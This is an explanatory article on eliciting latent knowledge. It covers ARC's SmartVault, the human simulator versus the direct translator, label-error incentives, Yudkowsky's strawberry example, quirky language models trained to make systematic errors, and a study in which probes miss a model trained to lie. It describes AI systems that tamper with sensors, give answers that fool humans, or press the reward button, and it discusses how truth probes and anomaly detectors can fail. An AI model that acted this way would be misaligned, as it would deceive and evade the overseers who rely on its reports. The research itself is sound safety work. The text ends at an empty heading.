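# Reporters that simulate idealized or better-informed humans

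## The reporter, direct translation and human simulation

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A system that has learned to predict the world may work out facts that its predictions never show, and the problem is how to get a truthful account of those facts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group founded by Paul Christiano, set out the problem in December 2021. An obvious remedy is to train a second model, a reporter, to answer people's questions about what the first model has worked out. But a reporter can score perfectly in training by giving the answer that some human would give. That human may be the person who wrote the training answers, or someone more careful, better equipped or better educated, and the difference matters a good deal. In August 2026 the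 AI developer Anthropic still counted eliciting a model's latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) build the problem around the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with a vast array of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI operates them.

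That system is built around a predictor. It takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate plan (a sequence of actions for the actuators), and predicts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out the plan. People watch and judge predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure goes through many plans and picks one whose predicted video looks good. This approach is attractive because nobody has to understand the plan itself, and the plans that defeat a clever robber may be far too complicated for a person to follow.

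The judgments, however, depend only on the video. A plan that protects the diamond and a plan that replaces it with a fake can produce the same video and so get the same judgment. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an explainer for general readers, a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the camera lens. The AI system may be capable of stopping him, but its training doesn't penalize letting him do it. The search could also find a plan that fakes the picture with no thief involved.

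Christiano and colleagues accept that more cameras would be a sensible precaution, but they do not want safety to depend on them, because people would have to keep adding sensors while the system kept searching for plans that fool them. They focus instead on the predictor's computation. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show after it has stopped showing the room, its computation must represent the tampering somewhere. They call this internal representation of events, including events that no sensor shows, the latent state. The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* restates the task as separating cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will "actually" stay from cases where it forecasts that the diamond will only appear to stay. An honest "no" to the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" would be enough for people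 to reject a plan, even if they did not know how the theft worked.

The reporter is supposed to supply that answer. Christiano and colleagues attach it to the predictor as a second "head", an extra output stage that uses the same internal computation as the video forecast. Training it requires reliable answers, which the labelers, the people who answer the training questions, cannot give about plans they do not understand. They can give them in simpler situations, so the proposal is to let a weak AI run the actuators, so that any tampering is obvious from the video and the actions, and to train the reporter only where the labelers are confident. The hope is that the reporter will still answer truthfully when the plans become too hard to follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight because the predictor already understands the situation, and the most natural way to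 answer may be to put that understanding into human language.

### Two ways of computing an answer

To find out what else the training could produce, Christiano and colleagues model the reasoning of both the predictor and the labelers as inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a rule giving the probability of its values once the variables pointing to it are settled, and together these rules determine the probability of every combination of values. Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of the others. This can be very hard in a large net, because it requires finding the best explanations for the observations.

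An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible observer can go wrong. Suppose a labeler gives a theft a probability of one in ten and camera tampering a probability of one in a thousand, and treats the two as independent. The camera shows whether the diamond is there unless someone has tampered with it, in which case it always shows the diamond. If the video shows the diamond, either no theft took place, with probability 0.9, or a theft took place and someone tampered with the camera, with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The probability that the diamond is gone is therefore 0.0001 / 0.9001, about one in nine thousand. The labeler says that the diamond is there, which is the right conclusion on this model of the world.

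The predictor's net may be quite different from the human's and lead to a different conclusion from the same evidence. If the predictor has learned that this plan makes the camera replay an old picture while a robber walks out with the diamond, the theft is nearly certain in its latent state.

The reporter that ARC wants, the direct translator, starts from this latent state. For each variable in the human's net, it applies a function that computes the variable's value from the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a human variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor may instead have a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The translator searches the points for the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers those coordinates, and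 sets the human variable to that option. It then answers the question from the variables the human would have consulted.

The human simulator extracts only the first part of the video, the plan and the predicted second part of the video from the predictor. It runs the human's own inference on these, as in the calculation above, and reports the result. If the simulated human is an ordinary observer of the video and the plan, with normal attention and no special equipment, knowledge or help, the reporter is a naive simulator. According to Christiano and colleagues, the direct translator fills in the human's net with what the human *should* believe, given what the predictor has inferred, while the human simulator fills it in with what the human *would* believe on seeing that video and plan.

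Their appendix defines both procedures precisely for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks probabilities over entire histories of the grid. The humans in this toy world see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, and they explain changes in these counts with a short list of objects, one of which has five cells and moves diagonally. To find the probability that such an object is at a given place and time, the translator converts the object into its pattern of cells and adds up the probability of every history that contains the pattern there. The simulator reduces each history to its counts, works out which objects a human would infer from them, and averages the human's probabilities over the histories. The cells affect the simulator's answer only through the counts.

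*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that it has no general way to specify the functions that translate between the two nets, or to show that such functions must exist. The intuition is that both nets make good predictions because both correspond to reality, so one could translate from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's net. The argument needs only situations in which the correct translation is clear, and the location of a diamond is clear enough.

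### Why the two agree in training

Let *v* be the first part of the video, *a* the plan, *w* the second part of the video and *z* the latent state. Let *H*(*v*, *a*, *w*) be the answer the labeler infers. The direct translator computes some function *T*(*z*). The human simulator recovers *v*, *a* and *w* from *z* and computes *H*(*v*, *a*, *w*). The training label is also *H*(*v*, *a*, *w*), so the human simulator matches every label.

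The translator matches the label wherever the labeler's answer is true. The labelers answer only where they are confident, and the argument assumes for now that they are also right, so the translator matches every label too. The naive simulator does as well, because an ordinary observer and the labeler reach the same conclusion on easy examples. All of these reporters therefore have the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Christiano and colleagues describe a concrete version in which the loss for an answer depends on the question, the answer, the two parts of the video and the plan. It does not depend on the latent state, so it cannot be used to tell whether the reporter used that state.

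If the labelers make mistakes, a reporter that copies those mistakes scores better than an honest one. If they make none, the two score equally well, and the outcome depends on which kind of reporter the training procedure happens to favor. One might try to influence the outcome with penalties on complexity or computation, but the baseline proposal does not include any.

The two reporters give different answers once the plans become sophisticated. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with identical predicted video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen it. The human simulator answers every question the same way in both worlds. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the direct translator says "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. The simulated human also sees the plan, but a plan that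 nobody can follow doesn't help distinguish the two worlds. With a human simulator, the search over plans therefore has the same problem as before, because it still rewards tampering that fools a person.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC examines proposals for ELK through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case, a way the world could be in which the strategy might fail. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead. The builder may then contest the case by asking for more detail, looking for inconsistencies, or arguing that training would yield the good reporter after all. If the objection holds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy. In the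 SmartVault argument, which is one round of this game, the builder proposed training on easy questions, the breaker supposed that the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets, and the bad reporter was the human simulator.

ARC hopes the game ends either with a strategy that survives every counterexample anyone can think of, or with a test case that defeats every strategy. Neither side has to be fully precise, but each must be able to add precision on request, much as a mathematician may leave a proof informal if they expect that someone could formalize it.

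Christiano had already described this way of working in *My research methodology*, which includes a case where asking for more detail mattered. He had imagined an AI that predicts the world by simulating physics at a very low level, but found that the story contradicted itself, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He dropped that version, but the difficulty returned in a less extreme one, where the model is merely lower-level or more alien than human concepts. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes the game as cooperative, since both players want the same thing. One risk is that researchers who keep adding one speculative danger to another may end up searching a small and contorted part of the space of possible solutions.

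A breaker does not win by producing just any wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues set three conditions:

- The model understands the question. It is sufficient that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question meant to clarify the terms.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question concerns something concrete and that the situation is a central example. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is a clear theft. Replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is a border case, and does not count.
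- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The most convincing sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

"Knows" is hard to define. The authors give further informal signs that a model knows a fact, such as a feature of its computation that reliably tracks the fact and helps the model predict well, but they offer no definition and leave the final decision to human judgment. This is less of a problem than it sounds as long as the counterexamples are as clear as a missing diamond.

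These counterexamples show that a failure is possible but not how often it would occur. The strategy must work even if the predictor happens to use a Bayes net, "regardless of how likely that is", as Christiano and colleagues put it. According to the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, such situations may or may not come up in practice, and the Bayes net is one of several test cases. In another, the AI reasons by deduction from premises that a neural network generates.

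A skeptic can fairly object that real networks do not reason so tidily. Christiano replies that they will probably contain steps resembling deduction and probability updating, and he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning. This argument rests on plausibility, and he allows that a method could work on simple models and then fail on messy ones. ARC studies the worst case because a method that works for human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to replace it. Training on easy questions might still generalize to honest answers.

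### Five test cases

Human simulators differ in what the simulated human can notice. The five invented thefts below make it easier to compare simulators on the same cases. Case C uses Christiano and colleagues' idea of a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. Cases D and E start from their example of an attack through corrupted computer memory and vary whether people could discover the principle behind it.

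In all five cases the diamond is gone, the predictor's latent state tracks the theft, and the question is "Is the diamond still in the room?" The direct translator answers "no" every time.

| Case | How the theft happens | What the video shows | Naive simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A robber lifts the diamond off its pedestal in front of a working camera. | The theft | "No" (right) |
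| B | A robber swaps in a fake, and his sleeve stays in a corner of the picture for a second. A hurried labeler misses it. | A diamond, and the sleeve | "No" (right) |
| C | The plan hacks the camera through one of a hundred software holes that people know of. | The diamond in place | "Yes" (wrong) |
| D | The plan makes the camera's computer read the same part of its memory over and over, until neighboring data change and an old picture replays. People could discover this effect, but these labelers do not know about it. | The diamond in place | "Yes" (wrong) |
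| E | The plan fools the camera through a regularity that the predictor learned from its data and that people, even with AI help, have not understood. | The diamond in place | "Yes" (wrong) |

The naive simulator gets B right because it simulates a human who watches with ordinary care, while the labeler was less careful that day. If B is in the training data, its label is the labeler's mistaken "yes", so training penalizes the naive simulator for its true answer.

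It fails in case C for a different reason. The ordinary observer knows what a software vulnerability is and may think of three or four, but finds no sign of those and concludes that the camera is working. Someone who checked all hundred would find the right one. That search would not help in D, because the observer's model of the world lacks the effect, although the observer could learn about it from an experiment or a textbook. In E there is no textbook to consult. Asking the labelers to take more care would not help either, because they would be checking the video against a model that lacks the relevant fact.

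Cases C, D and E all meet ARC's conditions for a counterexample, provided that the predictor understands the words of the question. E qualifies even though nobody outside the predictor could say how the camera came to show a diamond, because Christiano and colleagues require the human to understand only what it means for the diamond not to be in the room, not the events that led up to a theft.

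## Reporters that reproduce a particular labeler's mistakes

Training penalizes the naive simulator in case B, where the hurried labeler missed the sleeve. The most literal kind of human simulator is a reporter that imitates this particular labeler, including his haste. It answers "yes" as he did, so training does not penalize it.

So far *H*(*v*, *a*, *w*) has stood for both the answer a labeler infers from the evidence and the label in the training data. These differ when the labeler makes a mistake, so *L*(*v*, *a*, *w*) will denote the answer this labeler actually gives. The error-copying reporter computes *L*, so it matches the training data wherever the labeler's mistakes follow a pattern. The direct translator computes *T*(*z*) and disagrees with every label the labeler got wrong. In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues conclude that learning the translator in some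 sense requires zero systematic error.

### Predictable and random errors

A labeler's error is systematic if it depends on something the reporter can detect. For example, if a labeler misses every clue that stays on screen for less than a second, a reporter can learn this rule and predict when he will be wrong. If he instead presses the wrong key at random once in a thousand answers, whatever the video shows, no reporter can predict these errors. The best a reporter can do is give the true answer with 99.9% confidence, and the translator and the copier then incur the same loss.

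Many errors fall between these extremes. Suppose the labeler misses a brief clue 30% of the time. When a brief clue shows that the diamond is gone, the most likely label is "no", so a copier answers "no", but with only 70% confidence. Copying makes the answer itself false only in recognizable kinds of cases where the labeler is wrong more than half the time.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the errors are worth. Take a million yes/no labels, of which 0.1%, or a thousand, are wrong. One way to compare reporters is to add up the bits it takes to write down the reporter and the bits it takes to record where the labels depart from its answers. This is the minimum description length criterion, a rough model of any training procedure that trades fit against simplicity. With *n* labels and an error rate *p*, recording where the errors fall costs about

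*n* [*p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))] bits,

which for *n* = 1,000,000 and *p* = 0.001 comes to about 11,400 bits. The same figure is the total loss, measured in bits, of a translator that always puts 99.9% on the truth.

That is about 1,400 bytes, or 700 network parameters at 16 bits each. If the part of a reporter that predicts the labeler's errors takes fewer bits than this, the reporter gives a shorter description of the data than the honest one does. The table shows the most a copier can save this way, before subtracting the bits needed to model the labeler's habits.

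| Labels | Wrong labels | Do the errors follow a rule? | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Yes, all of them | 11,400 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Half do: the labeler errs in 500 of the 1,000 cases of one recognizable kind | 4,200 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | No | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | Yes, all of them | 114 bits |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 | Yes | 31 bits |

Memorizing the positions of the random errors would not help a reporter, because the list would take as many bits as it saves. At a fixed error rate, the saving from copying the labeler's habits grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the description of those habits stays the same length, so more data of the same quality strengthens the incentive to copy. Real training does not minimize description length exactly, so the figures indicate only the size of that incentive.

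Experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model (the student) learns from labels produced by a weaker model (the supervisor), partly test whether reporters copy their labelers' mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) notes that the student can end up predicting better than its supervisor, so students do not copy everything. The paper also shows mathematically that when training amounts to projecting the labels onto the functions the student can represent, only the part of the supervisor's errors that survives the projection affects the student. The accuracy of the labels is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they do. A more capable reporter can presumably represent more of a labeler's habits, so fewer of the labeler's errors would be harmless to it.

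### Two ways to copy the same errors

A reporter can reach the hurried labeler's "yes" in two ways. A labeler simulator is a human simulator whose model of the human includes this labeler's habits, and it never works out where the diamond is. A dishonest translator first computes *T*(*z*), as the direct translator does, and gets the answer that the diamond is gone. It then checks whether this is the kind of case the labeler gets wrong, and if so it changes the answer.

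A dishonest translator and a labeler simulator both match the labels, and their wrong answers look the same from outside. But the dishonest translator computes the true answer as an intermediate result. Anyone who could locate that result could extract it, or remove the step that alters it, and would then have a direct translator. This wouldn't work on a labeler simulator, because the truth is in the predictor's latent state but nothing in the reporter translates it.

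Christiano and colleagues would count a dishonest translator as substantial progress. They would be happy to show merely that the reporter with the lowest loss specifies internally how to do direct translation, even if it sometimes does something else, because they think this would address the hardest part of the problem. One of their proposals is to learn the translator together with the extra heuristics that help it score well in training, then remove the heuristics before using the translator. They put the chance of getting the kind of bad reporter this proposal needs below 50%, and the heuristics are not known in advance.

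Label errors alone are not enough to show which of these designs does best. In the example above, an honest translator with a 2,000-bit patch beats the unpatched translator by up to 9,400 bits. Whether it also beats the labeler simulator depends on whether translation takes fewer bits than simulation in the first place, which the errors do not determine.

The patch could still do harm outside the training data. Suppose its rule is "if the theft shows on screen for less than a second, answer that the diamond is there." A theft that never shows on screen meets this condition, so the dishonest translator would also answer "yes" in cases C, D and E. A narrower rule, which applies only when the theft is visible but for less than a second, would leave the true "no" in place there. If the training data contain brief clues but no invisible thefts, both rules fit equally well. Unlike with a labeler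 simulator, the truth would be recoverable under either rule.

### Yudkowsky's strawberry

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, gave a general form of the argument in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. In his example, developers want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it the concept, User1 places objects on the pedestal, and User2 watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there.

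Each label is the end of a causal chain. A farm grows a strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, and User2 sees it, judges that it is a strawberry and presses the button. The developers want the labels to identify strawberries, but the labels depend on User2's judgment and her button press. Several concepts separate the training examples well, including "strawberry", "thing that makes User2 think of a strawberry" and "anything that leads to a press of the button".

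These concepts do not fit the data equally well once the labels contain mistakes. Yudkowsky imagines that User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. The peel explains that label, not anything about strawberries or even User2's idea of them. A less extreme case is a plastic strawberry in the training set, since only a model of what fools User2 explains its label. A concept that refers to a later link in the chain captures the effects of earlier links, since real strawberries also lead to presses, but a concept that refers to an earlier link misses what happens afterwards. So if a learner understands the whole chain, its most accurate classifier of the labels includes a model of User2.

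The AI could then satisfy the learned goal with a plastic strawberry, or with a small robot that runs over and presses the button. Trying these out would not correct the AI, because each attempt would end with a button press. The problem might also appear late, since an AI that understands strawberries during development and human psychology only afterwards would seem well taught until it could grasp the better-fitting concept.

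A reporter that knows only what the vault's camera shows can't predict a slip on the banana peel, but one that also knows the state of the control-room floor can. Errors that count as random for a weak reporter can therefore become learnable as it grows more capable, which would move the banana peel case from the third row of the table above toward the first.

The Arbital entry suggests some possible solutions. One is to keep the AI's plans as close as possible to the examples labeled positive, down to the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Another is to get the AI to ask which concept the developers meant. A third is to force it to learn a simple relation between the strawberry and the label that does not pass through its model of User2. Yudkowsky worries that, under the third approach, the forbidden model could return as a very complicated "property" of the object on the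 pedestal that in effect encodes User2's reactions.

### ARC's reply

Christiano and colleagues accept that errors in the training data can lead a reporter to copy the labeler's mistakes. They cite Yudkowsky's entry, and read him as tentatively optimistic about current machine learning and worried about sufficiently powerful AI. But they give data quality a minor place in their report for three reasons. First, they see many promising ways to remove or tolerate errors, and they find it more plausible that the fundamental obstacle is that the translator and the simulator fit clean data equally well. Second, their simple training proposal could produce a simulator even from perfect data, so they expect to have to change the procedure, and until they know how, they may not know what kind of data it needs. Third, a procedure that favored the honest reporter on perfect data would still favor it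 with some small amount of error, and nobody can tell whether errors are a real barrier without knowing how much error the procedure can tolerate.

In the description-length example, if training favored the translator by the equivalent of 200 bits, that advantage would outweigh ten predictable errors among 10,000 labels, which are worth 114 bits. It would not outweigh a thousand predictable errors among a million labels.

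They also consider what Yudkowsky might mean by the "best possible" classifier, which could be the one that fits the training data best, the most natural one, or the one that would do best if the data kept growing. They find all three compatible with their focus on which reporter the training procedure favors. Yudkowsky's claim about the limit of advanced intelligence and ARC's hope for a margin can both be true, because a better classifier's advantage has to appear somewhere in the data, and carefully chosen data may leave that advantage very small.

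### Four remedies

**Penalizing only clear mistakes.** If a reporter has to predict the exact answer a person would give, every arbitrary choice in that answer gives the human simulator an advantage. Suppose a true answer has two equally good wordings, and the labeler's identity determines which one appears. Over a million labels, knowing the labeler's taste can improve predictions by up to a million bits, far more than the 11,400 bits from the actual errors. Christiano and colleagues propose scoring answers by approval instead of imitation. Their procedure generates an alternative to each answer and assigns a loss of 1 if the answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. An honest answer therefore incurs no loss for using a different but equally good wording.

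The rule is hard to apply to probabilities. If the diamond did stay in the room, it is not obvious that an answer giving this a 10% chance was unambiguously worse than one giving it 90%. Their solution is to have the reporter answer about one definite state of the world, sampled from the predictor, and to estimate probabilities by drawing many samples. The rule also protects an honest answer only when people recognize it as acceptable, a limit they do not dwell on. In case B the hurried labeler is sure that he saw the diamond, so he will mark the honest "no" as unambiguously worse than "yes".

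An AI critic could point out ways in which the labeler might be mistaken. In case B it would direct him to the corner of the picture where the sleeve appears, and he would correct his answer or decline to give one. Abstaining does no harm as long as enough cases remain in which people are confident and right. Christiano and colleagues expect the critic's task to be relatively easy for a system that can predict events and human judgments about them. But they mention that a sophisticated AI might be able to talk a person into doubting anything, so they have in mind critics trained through methods such as debate, which is part of the wider idea of amplifying human judgment with AI.

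**Learning from fewer examples.** If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, training tolerates any error rate well below one in 10,000, because the set will probably contain no errors. In the table, ten errors in 10,000 labels are worth a hundredth as many bits as 1,000 errors in a million, though the error rate is the same. But some ways of making learning efficient favor the simulator. For example, Christiano and colleagues want to avoid letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor, since sharing them may make it easier to imitate people. They also expect the hardest cases of ELK to need a lot of data, because the honest reporter in those cases is complex compared with the predictor.

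**Rechecking surprising data.** If the honest reporter needs a billion labels without a single mistake, the error rate has to be around one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think realistic care and paranoia could achieve this, but applying it to every label may cost too much, so they would apply it only where it matters. If a handful of wrong labels make the difference between the honest reporter and the simulator, those labels must have an unusually large influence on the result. To find them, one can take questions on which the two reporters disagree and look for the training examples that push the reporter toward the simulator's answer, for example with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example changed. People can then relabel those examples more carefully or discard them.

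At an error rate of one in a billion, a set of a billion labels has only a 37% chance of containing no errors. Raising that chance to 90% requires a rate of one in ten billion. Using more labelers does not easily achieve such low rates. Three people who each err once in a thousand labels would all be wrong together once in a billion only if their mistakes were independent, and systematic mistakes tend to be shared.

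Recent work on weak-to-strong generalization tries to sort good labels from bad. *Trust Functions* (2026) frames the problem as identifying which of the supervisor's labels are correct, and warns that confidently wrong labels can destabilize the student when the data shift. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors with systematic biases, and proposes retraining the student on the examples about which it is most confident. Confidence is a doubtful filter for a reporter, because a reporter that has already learned the labeler's systematic mistakes will be confident about those wrong labels too. ARC's version avoids this problem only if there are questions on which the two reporters are known to disagree.

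### Language models trained to make Bob's mistakes

Yudkowsky suggested that a toy model of his problem should include a labeler who sometimes makes systematic errors. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built something close to this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob".

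Bob follows rules that produce somewhat plausible mistakes. He says a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero. He judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another by whether the second contains a negation. He accepts the result of an addition problem if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one. The researchers trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets of yes/no questions of this kind, which gave 96 quirky models.

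They then looked for the correct answers inside the models using linear probes. A linear probe is in effect a very small reporter, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations trained to predict a yes/no label. In the most demanding test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt and correct labels, and applied them to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The probes' training data included no cases in which the model gave Bob's answer.

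The results are in AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking 0. The researchers set a floor, the score of probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts, and a ceiling, the score of probes trained on correct labels in Alice's, and measured the share of the distance that a probe covers:

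gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, which compares the activations for the same question with a "true" and with a "false" answer attached, reached 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

A model can therefore learn a particular person's mistakes while the right answer remains readable in its activations, which is what one would hope to find in a dishonest translator. The model may not compute Bob's answer from the true one, however. Bob's addition rule requires the true sum, but his rules about longitude and negation do not require the truth, and the best method recovered more of the gap on the hemisphere questions (92%) and the sentence pairs (86%) than on addition (81%). The models probably kept knowledge they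 had acquired earlier, and training on Alice's answers kept that knowledge useful. Training a reporter only on flawed labels would not encourage it to keep the truth in this way.

The probes also learned from correct labels, which labelers cannot be relied on to supply in ELK. A probe that Mallen and colleagues trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts is a closer comparison to ELK. When they applied it to Alice's contexts, where the model's output was correct, the probe did not begin to follow that output.

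The correct labels also did not fully determine what a probe would learn. In Alice's contexts, the right answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could be tracking either. Probes on the middle layers usually still reported the truth when Bob's name appeared, while probes on later layers sometimes reproduced the model's errors. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer on which a probe achieves at least 95% of the best gain over guessing.

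Results on the capitals and authors datasets support the view that copying a labeler's mistakes is not automatic. The erroneous labels were hard for the models to learn, and the floor and the ceiling were nearly the same.

### What later studies found

Mallen and colleagues also trained an anomaly detector on Alice's easy questions to flag cases in which the model's internal activity looks unusual, without extracting the truth. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

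That figure has not held up well. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) points out that all the normal examples used one name and all the quirky ones another, so a detector could succeed by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". Johnston and colleagues instead gave each character 16 names and tested the detectors on names absent from the detectors' training data. With the new names, detection on Mistral 7B, one of their two base models, got worse or no better on every dataset except one.

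Across both base models, Johnston and colleagues found detectors that worked very well on arithmetic, but none that worked everywhere. On questions about city populations, the average AUROC was 0.91 for Mistral 7B and 0.49, no better than guessing, for the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The study shows how easily a detector can pick up an accidental marker of the labeler and appear to detect the labeler's errors. It concerns anomaly detection, so it does not overturn the finding that probes can recover true answers.

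In their training runs, the models often learned to answer correctly first, and only later learned to answer Bob's questions differently. On some datasets, performance on held-out data got worse before the models began to treat the two characters differently, and the researchers left those datasets out. Stopping training early might therefore sometimes produce a reporter that hasn't yet learned the labeler's mistakes, although these models started with a good deal of knowledge and were trained on correct examples alongside the false ones.

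*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) seeks the model's knowledge without an external probe. It trains a second persona inside the model, with access to the model's internal states.

### Perfect labels

If ARC's remedies worked and no label was wrong, the copier would become an ordinary human simulator, which still ties with the direct translator. Cleaning the data fixes case B, but breaking the tie would require correctly labeled examples of cases like C, D and E, which the labelers cannot produce.

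*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an example of such a tie in a game where the truth is known. A language model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and is supposed to report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials with flawless truth labels gets exactly the same data as a probe trained to predict the prescribed answer. The true bit and the prescribed answer differ only on rival trials.

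Reinforcement learning had taught one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, to lie on every rival trial tested. A probe trained on ally trials and applied to its final layer scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. It ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse, so anyone using it as a truth detector would have believed the lies. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000.

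Checking performance on clean data may not settle the matter. In a version of the game with a different model, two probes both scored 100% on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Testing on the ally trials could not have distinguished them.

The game is simple, with one-word answers and the secret bit written into the prompt, so the successful probe may only have read a copy of the bit. The mixed training also used about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not run the comparison with equal numbers. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, mixed training still recovered it in the later layers, but in that version he could not train a model to lie reliably to rivals. Mixed training also requires correct labels for trials on which the model lies, and Jayabahu notes that these may not be available when building a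 monitor for a model nobody has yet caught lying.

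## Reporters that correct for labelers' mistakes

ARC's remedies try to prevent a labeler's mistakes or discard the affected labels. A developer can also ask several people the same question and use statistics to identify the mistaken answers. Where this works, the training labels no longer reflect one person's habits, so a reporter that copies those habits loses its advantage.

Another human simulator still fits the new labels. This corrected simulator predicts the answer the labeler would give from the same video and plan if he made no mistakes. It uses his concepts and his beliefs about how vaults and cameras work, without the mistakes he makes through haste.

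### Inferring a hidden answer from several labelers

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Observers make errors when they fill in a patient's record, and often nobody has the true answers to check them against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a model that estimates each observer's error rates without those answers.

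In this model each case has a hidden true answer *k*, which occurs with frequency *p*(*k*). When the true answer is *k*, labeler 1 gives the answer *r* with probability *e*₁(*r* | *k*), and the other labelers have error rates of their own. The full table of these probabilities for one labeler is his confusion matrix. It keeps different kinds of mistake apart, so a labeler may miss many thefts and still hardly ever report a theft that did not happen. The model also assumes that the labelers' answers are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. For three labelers, the probability of a set of answers is then

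Pr(*r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃) = Σₖ *p*(*k*) · *e*₁(*r*₁ | *k*) · *e*₂(*r*₂ | *k*) · *e*₃(*r*₃ | *k*).

The probability that the true answer is *k* is the term for *k* divided by the whole sum. A careful labeler's vote therefore moves the result further than a careless one's.

Neither the frequencies nor the error rates are known at the start, so Dawid and Skene estimate them in a loop, the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm:

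1. Guess the probability of each true answer in each case, for example from the share of labelers who chose it.
2. Treat these guesses as if they were right and compute the frequencies and each labeler's error rates from them. If the cases count as 100 thefts in total and a labeler answered "safe" in 10 of them, he misses 10% of thefts.
3. Use the formula with these rates to recompute the probabilities for each case.
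4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The loop works because labelers who are mostly right agree with one another more often than they would by chance. Two labelers are too few, because their answers to yes/no questions produce four patterns of votes, and so three independent frequencies, while the model has five unknowns (how often the true answer is yes, plus two error rates for each person). With three people there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* gives this argument for using three observers. Even with three, the assumption that labelers are mostly right is needed to rule out a second solution that fits equally well, in which every "safe" episode is really a theft and the labelers are wrong about nine times out of ten.

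Machine learning researchers adopted the model when developers began to buy labels in bulk from online workers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says that the model simplifies reality but calls it the workhorse of the field. Much of the later work concerns the loop, which can settle on a poor solution. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) computes a better starting point for the loop and proves that the result converges at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Other researchers added the difficulty of each question to the model, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) says it is unclear whether the votes are enough to determine the unknowns in these versions.

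*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) also reviews systems that skip the separate correction step. These systems train a classifier on the raw labels, jointly with a confusion matrix for each labeler. The classifier estimates the true answer, and the matrices convert it into what each person probably said. A reporter trained this way would resemble a dishonest translator whose errors can be removed by discarding the matrices. But the remaining classifier need not translate the latent state, since it only has to explain what the labelers' answers have in common.

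### Three labelers who miss the same thefts

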